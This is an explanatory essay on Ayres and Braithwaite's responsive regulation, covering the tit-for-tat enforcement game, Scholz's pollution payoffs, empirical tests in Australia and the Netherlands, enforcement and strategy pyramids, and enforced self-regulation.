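# Responsive Regulation: Ayres and Braithwaite's Enforcement Pyramid

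## The choice between punishing and persuading, and the 1992 book

Responsive regulation is an approach to enforcing business law in which the severity of the regulator's response depends on how the regulated firm or industry behaves. The regulator starts with persuasion, turns to harsher measures if the firm does not comply, and eases off once it does. Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, set out the approach in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), and agencies in many countries have since built it into their enforcement.

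Inspectors regularly have to choose between punishing and persuading. Suppose an inspector finds that staff at a nursing home have tied several residents to their chairs, which the standards there forbid. Restraint saves money, because a home needs fewer staff if the residents who might fall or disturb others cannot move. It was also once very common. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a 1986 federal survey in which Nevada's nursing homes physically restrained 77 per cent of their residents. The inspector could explain the harm to the director of nursing and agree on a date by which the restraints will go, or could record a violation and begin the process towards a fine or prosecution. Persuasion costs little and keeps the director cooperative, but a proprietor who cares only about the wage bill may agree to everything and change nothing. Punishment gets the proprietor's attention, but it may also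 lead a director who had wanted more staff all along to tell inspectors as little as possible.

### Deterrence and compliance

In 1980 the sociologist Albert Reiss named the two opposing views of this choice: the deterrence model, in which firms obey only under threat of sanctions, and the compliance model, in which persuasion secures obedience. Ayres and Braithwaite trace the deterrence model back to Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who thought lawmakers should have in mind the "bad man" looking for a way round the law, since the good man will follow it anyway. By their account, most scholars of regulation favoured deterrence and most working regulators favoured persuasion. The scholars suspected the regulators of capture, meaning that they had come to weigh the industry's interests as their own, while the regulators thought the scholars had no idea how to get results.

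In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984), the political scientist John Scholz described two styles of enforcement in practice. Inspectors who aim to deter watch a firm closely, follow up every suspicious sign and press for prosecution even over trivial violations. Cooperative inspectors visit less often, overlook technicalities and give firms plenty of time to fix serious problems.

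Some firms will take advantage of an agency that only persuades. Scholz draws on interviews that Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan conducted with inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace safety regulator. Many inspectors could recall at least one firm that had deceived them by secretly evading the rules after its good record had earned it relaxed inspections.

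Ayres and Braithwaite spend more time on the problems with punishment than on those with persuasion, perhaps because most of their academic readers needed less convincing about the latter. Litigation uses money that could have paid for inspections, and a mining inspectorate that prosecutes first will spend more time in court than in mines. Firms under threat also look for loopholes, the state writes a narrower rule to close each one, and the rulebook gets longer without getting more coherent. Inspectors then concentrate on small, visible violations and miss the underlying failures. In industries where technology changes quickly, the rules are out of date anyway, so inspectors have little to rely on except persuasion.

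Scholz gives a good example of the benefits that strict legalism can prevent. A California manufacturer persuaded the local air pollution agency that switching to a thicker oil would cut its hydrocarbon emissions by more than the scrubber the law required. The firm saved millions of dollars and the air was cleaner, but an agency that enforced the rule as written would have insisted on the scrubber.

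Punishment can also cause resentment. Bardach and Kagan found that heavy punishment breeds an organised culture of resistance, in which firms in an industry teach each other how to fight the regulator in court. Braithwaite saw the same thing on a smaller scale in nursing homes, where one administrator praised the inspectors who had just visited and called another set demoralising because they "always assume the worst". Ayres and Braithwaite claim that people who believe they are doing a decent job take a threat as an insult and stop policing themselves.

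Braithwaite later tested something close to this. *Trust and Compliance* (1994) used 1987 inspections of 410 Australian nursing homes and interviews with their directors, and found that inspectors' trust was associated with improved compliance. The finding fits the theory, but inspectors also showed more distrust towards homes that were at risk of slipping into poor care. Some of the association may therefore reflect good judgement about whom to trust rather than an effect of trust itself.

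Both Scholz and Ayres and Braithwaite quote an estimate by Chester Bowles, based on his experience at the American price control office during the Second World War. Bowles thought that about 20 per cent of firms would comply with any rule unconditionally, about 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the remaining 75 per cent would comply as long as the threat to the dishonest 5 per cent was credible. This is one administrator's impression, and the exact figures are unreliable. If they are roughly right, an agency that never punishes risks losing the cooperation of most firms, not just the few that would cheat anyway.

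### Two routes to one prescription

Braithwaite came to the question through coal mining. He grew up in Ipswich, a Queensland mining town where the Box Flat disaster killed 17 miners in 1972, and he had expected to write an angry book about deaths in the mines one day. The book he wrote was *To Punish or Persuade* (1985), which Daniel Elias, reviewing it for The Multinational Monitor, found more dispassionate than Braithwaite had first planned. At the time, Braithwaite was a senior research fellow in sociology at the Australian National University and had previously been a criminologist at the Australian Institute of Criminology, according to the author note in Braithwaite and Grabosky's *Occupational Health and Safety Enforcement in Australia*, a report from the same year.

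The book examines 39 mine disasters in Britain, the United States and Australia since 1960, along with the five American companies with the best safety records. Braithwaite concluded that violations of the regulations had caused the deaths in 25 of the disasters. This suggests that enforcement matters, but it doesn't show which kind would have helped, and neither does the comparison between countries. Deaths from accidents in American mines fell from 3,241 in 1907 to 70 in 1983, and Britain had a similar fall. Yet after Britain nationalised its mines, it punished less while the United States punished more. Braithwaite looked for causes unrelated to the type of sanction, and pointed to strong miners' unions and to large corporations taking over small mines.

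Elias reports that Braithwaite decided "both punishment and persuasion probably work", and that persuasion works because it is backed by the threat of punishment. He recommended trying persuasion first, because many managers want to run a safe mine and threats would alienate them. Companies that exploited this treatment should then face a tough response, partly because companies that had complied would otherwise feel like fools for doing so. He also sketched a "pyramid of escalation", the precursor of the pyramids in the 1992 book.

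Scholz started from a much bleaker view of business. In his 1984 article and a companion paper on voluntary compliance that year, he did not assume that firms had a conscience. He granted that some comply out of civic duty, but doubted that duty explained all the voluntary compliance researchers had observed. He therefore asked whether an agency and a firm could keep cooperating if each pursued only its own interests. Treating enforcement as a repeated game, he concluded that they could, provided the agency cooperates first and then responds in kind to what the firm does, a strategy known as tit-for-tat.

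Scholz and Braithwaite thus recommended much the same conduct for different reasons. Both recommended forgiveness, meaning leniency toward a firm that has reformed. Scholz's reason was that it widens the gap between what a firm gains by cooperating and what it gains by fighting, while Braithwaite's was that it builds the firm's commitment to obeying in future. Punishment is purely a deterrent in Scholz's model, but Braithwaite thought that it also teaches people what is wrong.

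Ayres and Braithwaite are more confident in the advice because of this agreement, since they think advice that follows from opposite accounts of human motivation is more likely to work with real firms. I think the agreement shows only that, if both arguments are sound, a regulator can act on the advice without first settling what motivates business. It doesn't show that either argument describes what happens between real agencies and real firms. Braithwaite (1989) acknowledged this in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, where he presented the combined theory as tentative, called for fieldwork, and observed that Scholz's model implied an equality of power between regulator and firm.

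Ayres, then jointly appointed at the American Bar Foundation and Northwestern University, brought economic analysis. Colin Scott, in *The regulatory state and beyond*, describes the 1992 book's enforcement theory as Braithwaite's research data combined with Ayres's game theory. The data came from a decade of fieldwork on corporate offending. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspections in the pharmaceutical, coal and nursing home industries, and had studied 96 Australian regulatory agencies with Peter Grabosky.

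Ayres and Braithwaite have disagreed in print about who contributed what. In *Responsive regulation: A co-author's appreciation*, Ayres (2013) argued that Braithwaite's contribution was "disproportionate", and Braithwaite (2013) set out to refute him in *Relational republican regulation*, in the same issue of the journal. Braithwaite's list of publications gives some support to both. He alone wrote the 1982 article behind the chapter on enforced self-regulation, but the 1991 and 1992 articles behind two other chapters are joint work. According to Braithwaite's website, the work became known as "responsive regulation" only after Ayres joined.

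### The deregulation debate and the book's proposals

The 1992 book is subtitled *Transcending the Deregulation Debate*. Through the 1980s, under Ronald Reagan in the United States and Margaret Thatcher in Britain, one camp wanted less regulation of business and the other wanted stricter rules and tougher enforcement. Ayres and Braithwaite thought the argument had gone stale and that both sides had misread the decade. They saw "regulatory flux", with governments cutting regulation in some places while adding it in others.

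Ayres and Braithwaite's American evidence consists mostly of enforcement counts. The Environmental Protection Agency's actions under the Clean Water Act fell to 27 per cent of their 1977 peak early in Reagan's first term, but by 1984, after a backlash, they were 30 per cent above that peak. The workplace safety regulator imposed no penalties over $100,000 in Reagan's first term and 57 in his second. In Britain, when the Thatcher government shifted nursing home places from the public sector to private operators, some 200 local inspectorates emerged to oversee them. Such counts measure how active agencies are and provide little evidence of how safe people are, and Ayres and Braithwaite concede that the workplace regulator lost many staff under Reagan. But the figures do support their limited claim that regulation was not about to disappear and that it was useful to argue about how to do it.

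The proposals fill four chapters, which readers can take separately:

- Regulators should display two pyramids of increasingly severe measures, one for use against a single firm and one for a whole industry, and should move up or down them as the firm or industry behaves.
- Tripartism would bring a public interest group into the dealings between regulator and firm, as a guard against capture.
- Under enforced self-regulation, firms write their own rules, the state approves them, and the state enforces them if the firm does not.
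- With partial-industry regulation, the state regulates only one firm or a few, so that they keep the rest of the industry competitive while any mistake by the regulator leaves the other firms unharmed.

*Responsive regulation (2)*, a post on the scholarly blog Regulatory Frontlines, attributes much of the book's success to the synthesis it offered both camps and to practical examples that working regulators could use. Others had written about responsive law before, notably Philippe Nonet and Philip Selznick in 1978, but their work was not taken up nearly as widely.

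Ayres and Braithwaite advise against reading the book as a manual. They warn early on that responsive regulation is "not a clearly defined program", and call it an attitude that can lead to many different policies, depending on the context, history and regulatory culture of the place. Two people who both understand it may recommend different things in the same case. Braithwaite has since described flexible listening as more fundamental to it than the pyramid. The less definite the method is, the harder it is to say that an agency tried it and failed.

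### What moves a firm

Much of the case for flexibility rests on Braithwaite's picture of what goes on inside companies. Scholz treated the firm as a single actor that wants to keep its costs down, but in his fieldwork Braithwaite repeatedly found people who wanted other things as well.

Business managers could care about reputation and duty as well as profit. With the legal scholar Brent Fisse, Braithwaite interviewed executives of large corporations that had been through public scandals. Neither serious damage to profits nor fear of it was widespread among these companies, but the executives still cared deeply about the publicity because they valued a good name for its own sake. Where the regulator never prosecuted anyone, for-profit nursing homes still often agreed to costly changes when inspectors asked for them. When a researcher asked why, managers would say that it was the law, or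 that the inspector was right about what the residents needed.

Some economists will say that these managers were serving their own interests in a less obvious way, perhaps for the satisfaction of feeling honest. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that if self-interest is defined to include altruism, it no longer explains anything. An inspector needs to know which appeal will persuade a particular manager at the time, and a manager who is proud of her principles may become more resistant if someone offers her an incentive.

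I am more worried that a manager talking to an inspector, with a researcher in the room, has a strong reason to sound principled. Braithwaite accepts that some of what he heard was humbug. The homes that spent substantial money without facing a penalty are much better evidence than anything people told him, though the book contains no count of them.

Money and duty also combine in different ways. Many homes pursue profit only once they have met a minimum standard of care, a priority that philosophers call a lexical ordering. The minimum can be dismally low. Even so, Braithwaite came across two bleak homes whose proprietors kept looking after residents who could no longer pay, at a substantial loss. One of those residents was a recent refugee from Vietnam with no right to Australian benefits. Church and charitable homes often reverse the order and give the best care they can, provided the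 home can stay in business. Senior executives at one unusually profitable American company wanted their staff not to think about cost at all, because they believed this would attract wealthy residents.

People in the same company can also want different things. Safety directors at coal mines would privately tell the inspector that head office had refused to pay for a repair but would pay if the inspector insisted. A nursing home administrator said of inspectors, "Without them we'd have no power with the proprietor." An inspector who arrives as a tough enforcer hears less of this, and so may have a weaker case against the people who deserve punishment.

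Ayres and Braithwaite also find this division within individuals. One administrator cried when inspectors reported their findings, and protested that she cared about her patients. One inspector agreed, but another was unconvinced. Braithwaite then watched her at work for three days and saw a caring self, a dictatorial self and an economically rational self at different moments. Inspectors learn to work with this by telling a manager that everyone in the room wants what is best for the residents. They know that this may not be true, but that the manager can hardly deny it.

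Some breaches have no motive. Scott recalls a classification by Kagan and Scholz that includes firms that respect the law, firms that calculate whether to comply, and firms too badly organised to comply even if they want to.

Braithwaite's data do not show how common any of these types is. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that a count would help much, since the same company can look unscrupulous one month and responsible the next. They advise the inspector to try persuasion even on a firm with a bad reputation, and to choose the next step based on how the firm responds.

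## The first response: persuade, then answer in kind

An inspector who follows that advice is playing something close to tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating first and then doing whatever the other side did last. The argument that this works even against a selfish firm starts from the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the example of two countries with trade barriers against each other. Both would gain from free trade, but either would lose by removing its barriers alone, so the barriers stay.

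Players who meet only once, or who know how many times they will meet, have no selfish reason to cooperate. Cooperating in the last round earns nothing, so there is no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Cooperation becomes possible when neither player knows which round will be the last. To find out how best to play this version, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs to a tournament. The 14 entries and a program that chose at random all played each other. The winner was the simplest entry, tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto. Axelrod circulated the results and received 62 entries for a second tournament. Several were attempts to improve on tit-for-tat, but tit-for-tat won again.

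Scholz points out that tit-for-tat doesn't outscore any individual opponent. It did well overall because it kept cooperation going with any program that would cooperate, and lost only one round to those that never did. That suits an agency, which isn't trying to beat the firm. The strategy is also easy to recognise, so a firm can see retaliation coming and has less reason to test the agency.

### Scholz's pollution game

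Scholz built his version of the game from two pollution cases in California. In one, as with the thicker oil, the agency accepted a cheaper and more effective alternative to the required scrubber. In the other, the two sides fought over a similar rule. The dispute delayed the firm's modernisation for several years, and the firm installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it at minimal efficiency. Scholz put rough numbers on these two outcomes and made up the other two. Ayres and Braithwaite, who reprint the game, describe the pollutant as sulphur, although the original cases involved hydrocarbons.

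| | Agency cooperates | Agency deters |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | 100 tons removed; firm pays $2m | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4m |
| **Firm evades** | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1m | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3m |

The firm defects by misleading the agency about how much pollution its alternative method removes, while enjoying the flexible treatment meant for honest firms. The agency defects by letting the firm develop the alternative and then demanding the scrubber as well. The firm then pays about $1.5 million for its cooperative effort and another $2.5 million for the scrubber. In the cooperative California case, each side worried that the other would defect. The firm sent formal letters about its progress, and the agency would discuss them only unofficially, by phone.

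In a single round, both should defect. Evading saves the firm $1 million whether the agency is flexible or strict, and strictness removes another 25 tons whether the firm complies or evades. The result is 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million, although cooperation would have removed 100 tons for $2 million.

When the game repeats, the outcome depends on the discount parameter, the weight a player gives to the next round relative to this one. It combines the player's impatience with the chance of another round. Scholz took 20 per cent as a typical cost of capital for an industrial company, and set the parameter at 0.8 for a firm almost certain to face the agency again. If the same firm thought there was only an even chance of another round, its parameter would be 0.4.

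Axelrod worked out how high the parameter must be for cooperation between tit-for-tat players to be stable. Let T be the payoff from defecting alone (the temptation), R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the "sucker's payoff" from cooperating alone. The parameter must exceed both of these fractions:

- (T − R) / (T − P), so that cooperating beats defecting in every round
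- (T − R) / (R − S), so that cooperating beats alternating between defection and cooperation

If neither of those strategies does better than cooperating, no other strategy does. In Scholz's game, the agency's fractions are (125 − 100) / (125 − 75) and (125 − 100) / (100 − 50), which both equal 0.5. The firm's payoffs are negative because they are costs, but its fractions also both equal 0.5.

Against a tit-for-tat agency, a firm that always complies pays $2 million in every round. A firm that always evades pays $1 million in the first round and $3 million in each round after that. One that alternates, starting with evasion, pays $1 million, then $4 million, then $1 million again. Scholz gives formulas for adding up these costs, discounting later rounds by the parameter *w*. The figures here are calculated from his payoffs, and he did not publish them himself.

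| Firm's strategy | Formula ($m) | *w* = 0.8 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 2 / (1 − *w*) | $10.0m | $4.0m | $3.33m |
| Always evade | 1 + 3*w* / (1 − *w*) | $13.0m | $4.0m | $3.0m |
| Alternate | (1 + 4*w*) / (1 − *w*²) | $11.7m | $4.0m | $3.1m |

At 0.8, evading saves the firm $1 million immediately but adds $4 million to its later costs. At 0.4, evading adds only about $0.67 million to those costs, so the firm gains by doing it.

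The same arithmetic shows why the agency has to forgive. Suppose a firm with a parameter of 0.8 has just evaded, and the agency has turned strict. If the agency forgives a return to compliance, complying would cost the firm $4 million in the first round and $2 million in each later round, a total of $12 million, while evading forever would cost $15 million. If the agency stayed strict regardless, complying would cost $4 million every round, or $20 million in total, and the firm would do better to keep evading.

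Scholz also explored what moves the threshold, using a made-up workplace safety example in which it starts at 0.67. If the agency lets cooperative firms use methods that are 10 per cent cheaper, the threshold drops to 0.23. But if inspectors get better at monitoring cooperative firms, so that complying costs $9,550 instead of $9,400, it rises to 0.92. An agency that keeps demanding more from cooperative firms will therefore eventually lose their cooperation. Raising the penalty by the same amount for everyone doesn't change the threshold, because it depends only on the difference between how the agency treats cooperative and uncooperative firms.

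This shows that cooperation can last between selfish players, but not that it will emerge. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that whenever mutual cooperation is stable, infinitely many less profitable patterns are stable too, and they assume that the players will choose the most profitable one. But they suspect that many agencies have no real temptation to defect, in which case only the firm needs deterring and cooperation is easier to sustain.

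### Firms that already mean to comply

The case for persuading first doesn't depend on discounting when managers have mixed motives. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine a taxpayer called Smith, who considers himself honest and has claimed too large a deduction by mistake. If the auditor treats him as a cheat and threatens him with punishment, Smith stops trying to understand the law and starts trying to beat the tax office. If the auditor assumes that he misread the rules, he is more likely to apologise and offer to repay the money. This hypothetical example fits the association between trust and compliance that Braithwaite later found in Australian nursing homes.

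Forgiveness helps with these managers too. Once a firm has reformed, the regulator treats its responsible side as its real character all along, which gives managers a reputation to live up to. They lose that reputation if the regulator keeps bringing up the old offence.

Friendly inspectors also learn more. Ayres and Braithwaite report that inspectors in American and Australian nursing homes rarely finish a visit without a useful tip-off from staff. Some informants speak up because they think it is right, others because they expect it to make their own punishment less likely. The second group would have no reason to talk to an agency that never punished anyone, so the tip-offs support a mixture of persuasion and punishment rather than persuasion alone.

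The mix of firms matters too. If Bowles's wartime impression is even roughly right, an agency that starts with punishment treats 95 of every 100 firms as suspects in order to catch the five that set out to evade the rules.

### Where tit-for-tat fails

Tit-for-tat does little when the regulator and the firm will never meet again. Ayres and Braithwaite give the examples of a customs offender in a foreign country and many types of fraud. The discount parameter is then zero, and a firm that cares only about money will cheat every time. Even so, the state has the resources to punish only the most serious of these offences. For the rest, Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that it may still do better to ask offenders to put things right voluntarily and accept that only some will.

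Some firms don't respond to incentives. Regulators told Braithwaite about nursing home proprietors who resented government instructions so much that they let themselves be put out of business, although he never met one himself. Fines won't work on such people, so the agency needs a sanction that incapacitates them, such as revoking the licence. Firms close to bankruptcy do respond to incentives, but they care little about future rounds. Scholz suggests, more speculatively, that cooperation will also decline when interest rates rise.

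A more common problem is that the agency can't tell whether a firm has complied. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Jonathan Bendor's work on how this uncertainty can undermine tit-for-tat. Suppose both sides are playing the strategy, and an inspector wrongly concludes that a compliant firm has cheated. The agency turns strict for a round. The firm retaliates by evading in the next round, when the agency is flexible again, and the agency then retaliates for that. With Scholz's payoffs, the firm's cost would alternate between $4 million and $1 million, averaging $2.5 million instead of $2 million, and the agency would average 87.5 tons instead of 100. Tit-for-tat has no way to end this cycle, so one side has to depart from it and let a defection pass.

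Slow detection also weakens the threat. Scholz treats it as a longer gap between rounds. If a firm's parameter is 0.8 per year and the agency takes two years to discover what the firm did, the effective parameter is 0.64. With a four-year delay, it would be about 0.41, too low for cooperation in the pollution game. Large caseloads make such delays more likely. Scholz quotes Bardach and Kagan's figures of 1,515 sites per inspector at the American workplace safety regulator and 63 at California's milk and dairy division.

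An agency might try to make up for weak detection by retaliating more harshly. In vindictive tit-for-tat, a player answers each defection with several, which leads to a downward spiral against an ordinary tit-for-tat player. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued that the strategy could still work if the players dealt with each other in separate episodes, as politicians do when they fight a primary election and then make up, remembering who is dangerous to cross. Ayres and Braithwaite agree that much regulation is episodic. A nursing home inspection team negotiates its report and a plan of action, checks on progress for a month or two, and then stays away for a year or more. But they doubt that business executives drop grudges as readily as presidential candidates do. They also object that repeatedly punishing firms that are now obeying the law would undermine the state's legitimacy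 and therefore voluntary compliance.

### Tests with real agencies

Responsive regulation became popular with policymakers before there was much research on whether it worked. Mascini and van Wijk (2008), in *‘Vis ruikt nou eenmaal zo’* ("That's just how fish smells"), considered this remarkable because the same policy circles talked so much about evidence.

*Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (Nielsen and Parker, 2009) is the most direct test of tit-for-tat. In 2004 and 2005, 999 large Australian businesses answered a postal survey about the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the national competition regulator. The test examined how firms thought they and the regulator had reacted to each other during an investigation, so it presumably rests on the smaller number that had been investigated. Nielsen and Parker tested two versions of the theory, one based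 on tit-for-tat and the other on restorative justice, an approach to wrongdoing that relies on dialogue and repairing the harm.

They found little evidence that tit-for-tat was happening at all. Where it did happen, they found a small amount of evidence that it affected firms' behaviour as the theory predicts, and none that it affected their attitudes. The restorative version had clearer effects on attitudes but none on behaviour.

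These critics were not hostile, and Braithwaite had helped set up the survey. A defender can reasonably say that regulators seldom used the strategy, so it has not been fairly tested. The 1992 book contains another possible reply, which is that an agency may be tough with a plant manager while cooperating with his company. A search for alternating moves between one agency and one firm could miss this. Neither reply helps much with the split between behaviour and attitudes, though. Ayres and Braithwaite expected the same strategy to deter the calculating firm and strengthen the commitment of the responsible one, but no single approach in this survey clearly did both.

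A later analysis of the same survey was more favourable. *The Fels Effect* (Parker and Nielsen, 2011) examined firms' opinions of the regulator shortly after the departure of Allan Fels, a chairman known for publicising its cases aggressively. One person interviewed before the survey complained that the regulator's officials "lull you into a false sense of security and then they slam you", which describes well how an agency's defection looks to a firm. Some businesses saw the regulator as threatening and some as unthreatening, while a minority saw it as both strong and fair. Seeing it as a threat had some influence on how firms managed compliance, while the view that it was strong and fair was associated with better compliance management and better attitudes.

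Parker and Nielsen conclude that responsive regulation is possible but difficult to achieve. Their finding supports the theory's general picture of a good regulator more than it supports tit-for-tat, since a firm can think a regulator strong and fair even if the two have never responded to each other's conduct. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because well-run firms may have better experiences with the regulator. Parker and Nielsen think that a firm's resources and management style probably explain more of its compliance than its opinion of the regulator does.

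In *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, Mascini and van Wijk (2009) used observation of inspectors, interviews and a survey to examine whether inspectors could carry out the strategy. Inspectors used different styles in comparable cases, and obstacles kept them from using the style that best suited the case. Firms also tended to experience inspectors as more coercive than the inspectors intended. This last finding is a particular problem for tit-for-tat, because a firm that mistakes persuasion for coercion may retaliate against an agency that thinks it is still cooperating.

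Supporters usually respond to the inconsistency by calling for better preparation. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a review of the evidence, concludes that front-line staff need guidance, training or both to handle the extra discretion, and that without it agencies risk favouritism and uneven application of the law. Training could plausibly make inspectors' styles more alike, but it is less clear that it would change how a nervous restaurant owner hears a polite warning from someone who can impose a fine. In *Really responsive regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2007) want regulators to consider how a firm operates and understands its situation, as well as its attitude and the constraints on the agency itself. This might prevent some misunderstandings, but it would also require considerably more work from the inspector.

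Tit-for-tat may also work better under some laws than others. Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, argues from earlier theory and ethnographic studies that it is most likely to succeed where the law matches people's moral views. People need to support what the law requires, accept the authority of whoever made it, and agree with how it assigns blame. If they think a breach was an innocent mistake but the law treats it as an offence, they will see punishment as aggression, even if the inspector patiently tried persuasion first. The paper does not test this hypothesis, but researchers could do so by comparing how firms respond to the same agency when it enforces popular and unpopular rules.

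## Building the pyramids and moving up and down them

Under tit-for-tat a regulator knows when to get tough, but not how tough to get. Ayres and Braithwaite fill this gap with the enforcement pyramid, a ranked set of measures that an agency can use against a single firm. Their example has six steps. A nursing home whose staff tie residents to their chairs might meet them in this order:

1. Persuasion. The inspector and the director agree on a deadline. This is enough for a director who didn't know the rule or already wanted to change.
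2. A warning letter. The home misses the date, so the agency puts the breach in writing and spells out what comes next. The proprietor can still comply without paying a penalty.
3. A civil penalty. The agency takes away some or all of the money that the home saved on staff.
4. Criminal prosecution. A conviction adds public disgrace, which can move managers whom a fine would not.
5. Suspension of the licence. The home can't operate until it changes its practices.
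6. Revocation of the licence. The home closes for good.

If a home breaks the rules because its managers are incompetent, the agency can urge them to hire a consultant. The home moves up the pyramid when it fails to comply at its current step, and moves back down when it reforms. Ayres and Braithwaite care more about how the measures are ranked than about these particular measures, which they think would suit pollution or workplace safety but not banking.

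The width of each layer shows its share of the agency's enforcement activity. Persuasion is the widest because most cases should end there, and revocation is the narrowest because few firms should get that far. These widths are a prediction about how firms will behave once they believe the agency will keep escalating. An agency that prosecutes often hasn't broken a rule of the method, but it may have failed to convince firms that it will escalate.

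Suspension and revocation are at the top because they work even on a firm that won't cooperate. Persuasion works only if a manager will listen, and a fine works only if the manager cares about money. Neither works on proprietors who would rather close than obey, and Ayres and Braithwaite think such people can do the most damage. Incapacitation, temporary or permanent, still stops them. But when a license is revoked, residents lose their home and staff lose their jobs, which is a good reason to try everything else first.

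### Why one drastic penalty is weak

Many agencies' only serious power is to suspend or withdraw a licence. An agency could never take a television station off the air over an ordinary breach, for example, because the penalty is too drastic, so the threat has little credibility. Ayres and Braithwaite see the same problem in criminal justice, where jurors who think the death penalty is too harsh for rape will acquit rapists.

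They illustrate it with five offences, A to E, in rising order of seriousness, and only two penalties. The public thinks the penalties suit offences C and D. Both are too harsh for A and B, so the agency can't punish those offences at all. Both are too lenient for E, so a firm bold enough to commit E may gain more than it would lose from either penalty. The agency needs at least three more penalties, two milder and one harsher.

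A longer list of penalties also makes the agency harder to predict. The firm has to guess which ones the agency could get past the courts and the politicians, and even expensive lawyers may not know. That makes it easier for the agency to bluff.

Ranked penalties also reduce the gain from stalling. In 1985 Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin showed that when firms can negotiate over compliance, they often gain by holding out, because delay postpones the cost and the agency may settle for less. Suppose a firm owes a $1 million repair and can earn 20 per cent a year on its money, the rate Scholz used. Each year of delay is worth about $200,000. If the agency fines the firm $50,000 a year, the firm gains $150,000 every year and can stall forever. If the fine instead starts at $50,000 and doubles each year, the firm gains $100,000 in the second year, nothing in the third, and loses $200,000 in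 the fourth.

Even then, the firm does best by stalling for two years. To remove the gain entirely, the agency has to start higher on the pyramid or escalate faster. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest monitoring by trade unions and more frequent inspections, which would help. But they also want the agency to escalate patiently, with plenty of warning and enough time to comply before each step, and a calculating firm can use that time to stall.

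The upper steps are expensive for the agency too, unless the firm helps with its own punishment. The American securities regulator persuaded Gulf Oil and the brokerage E. F. Hutton to pay for independent lawyers, who reported publicly on the misconduct and on which senior managers should be fired or demoted. A firm that accepts such terms returns to normal treatment sooner, while one that refuses faces a harsher penalty.

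### A second pyramid for whole industries

The pyramid of regulatory strategies applies the same idea to an industry. It has four levels in the book's main example:

- Self-regulation, in which the government may negotiate the goal but leaves the industry to decide how to reach it.
- Enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules and the state stands behind them.
- Command regulation with discretionary punishment, in which the government writes detailed rules and officials decide which breaches to punish.
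- Command regulation with automatic punishment, in which officials have no such choice. Ayres and Braithwaite compare this to an army that burns the bridges behind it to show that it won't retreat.

The government moves up a level when an industry abuses its freedom, and down when the industry performs well. Each move up gives the state more power to compel, but makes regulation less flexible and more adversarial. It also affects firms that did nothing wrong, which gives them and their trade association a reason to discipline the offenders.

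Australian supermarkets show how this can work. After a bill in one Australian parliament proposed to make shops put a price on every item, the retailers' association negotiated a code for computerised checkouts with the competition regulator and consumer groups. Under the code, shoppers get a product free if they find that the checkout charges the wrong price for it. Customers therefore do most of the enforcement, and the retailers avoided a law they disliked.

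Baldwin and Black object that this pyramid has no method for judging when an industry has failed badly enough to justify the next level. This gap is serious because, while an inspector can see whether one nursing home has untied its residents, a government may need years of data to learn whether an industry's code is working, and the industry will often be the main source of those data.

### Enforced self-regulation

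Ayres and Braithwaite thought that the middle of the second pyramid most needed new ideas, since governments already had long experience with both self-regulation and punishment. Their proposal divides the work like this:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writing the rules | The firm, to suit its own operations |
| Approving the rules | The agency, which rejects any that fall below the legal minimum, after public interest groups have had a chance to comment |
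| Monitoring | A compliance group inside the firm, which the agency audits |
| Enforcing | The firm, which corrects breaches and disciplines staff, and the state, which can prosecute breaches of the approved rules |

If managers overrule the compliance group, its director must tell the agency, and commits a crime by keeping quiet.

The main attraction is that insiders can find more. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. A quality manager at another plant suspected that the laboratory staff were ignoring bad results, so he tested them by slipping weak samples into their work, which a government inspector had no legal power to do.

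Rules for one firm can also be simpler than rules for everyone, and the agency can change them faster. Approving thousands of sets of rules may be manageable. American mine safety officials, who already approved plans for roof supports, ventilation and dust control that mining companies had written, told Braithwaite that most took only a couple of working days, though innovative plans could take up to 30. Courts enforced these plans as law. An official of the Vanhoose Coal Company got 60 days in prison for failing to follow the company's approved roof plan, after a roof fall killed one miner and injured another. Ayres and Braithwaite knew of no other case in which an executive had gone to prison for breaking privately written rules. No agency yet ran the complete scheme.

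The biggest weakness, and the one that most worried readers of the early drafts, is that the compliance group works for the firm it is supposed to police. Ayres and Braithwaite would have the group report to the chief executive or a board committee, and would let compliance staff control each other's pay and promotion. In some American drug companies, only the chief executive could overrule the quality director's decision on a batch, and had to do it in writing, so few would risk their reputation for one batch. The threat of prosecution would also give compliance directors a strong reason to report their employer.

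Ayres and Braithwaite admit that managers would still find ways to apply pressure, such as refusing travel requests or handing out bad offices. But they say Braithwaite had seen many tough compliance groups win arguments with executives, and that examiners employed by American mines regularly recorded serious violations for government inspectors to read. This shows that independence is possible in companies that want it or have to allow it. It is weaker evidence about the firms this level is for, which the government has pushed into the scheme because they abused self-regulation. Small firms can't support an independent group, so the government would have to keep inspecting them directly.

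### The benign big gun

Ayres and Braithwaite also claim that a taller pyramid has a wider base. They argue that the more severe the harshest penalty is, the more firms will comply at the persuasion stage and the less the agency will need to punish anyone. They call an agency that has very severe powers but rarely uses them a "benign big gun."

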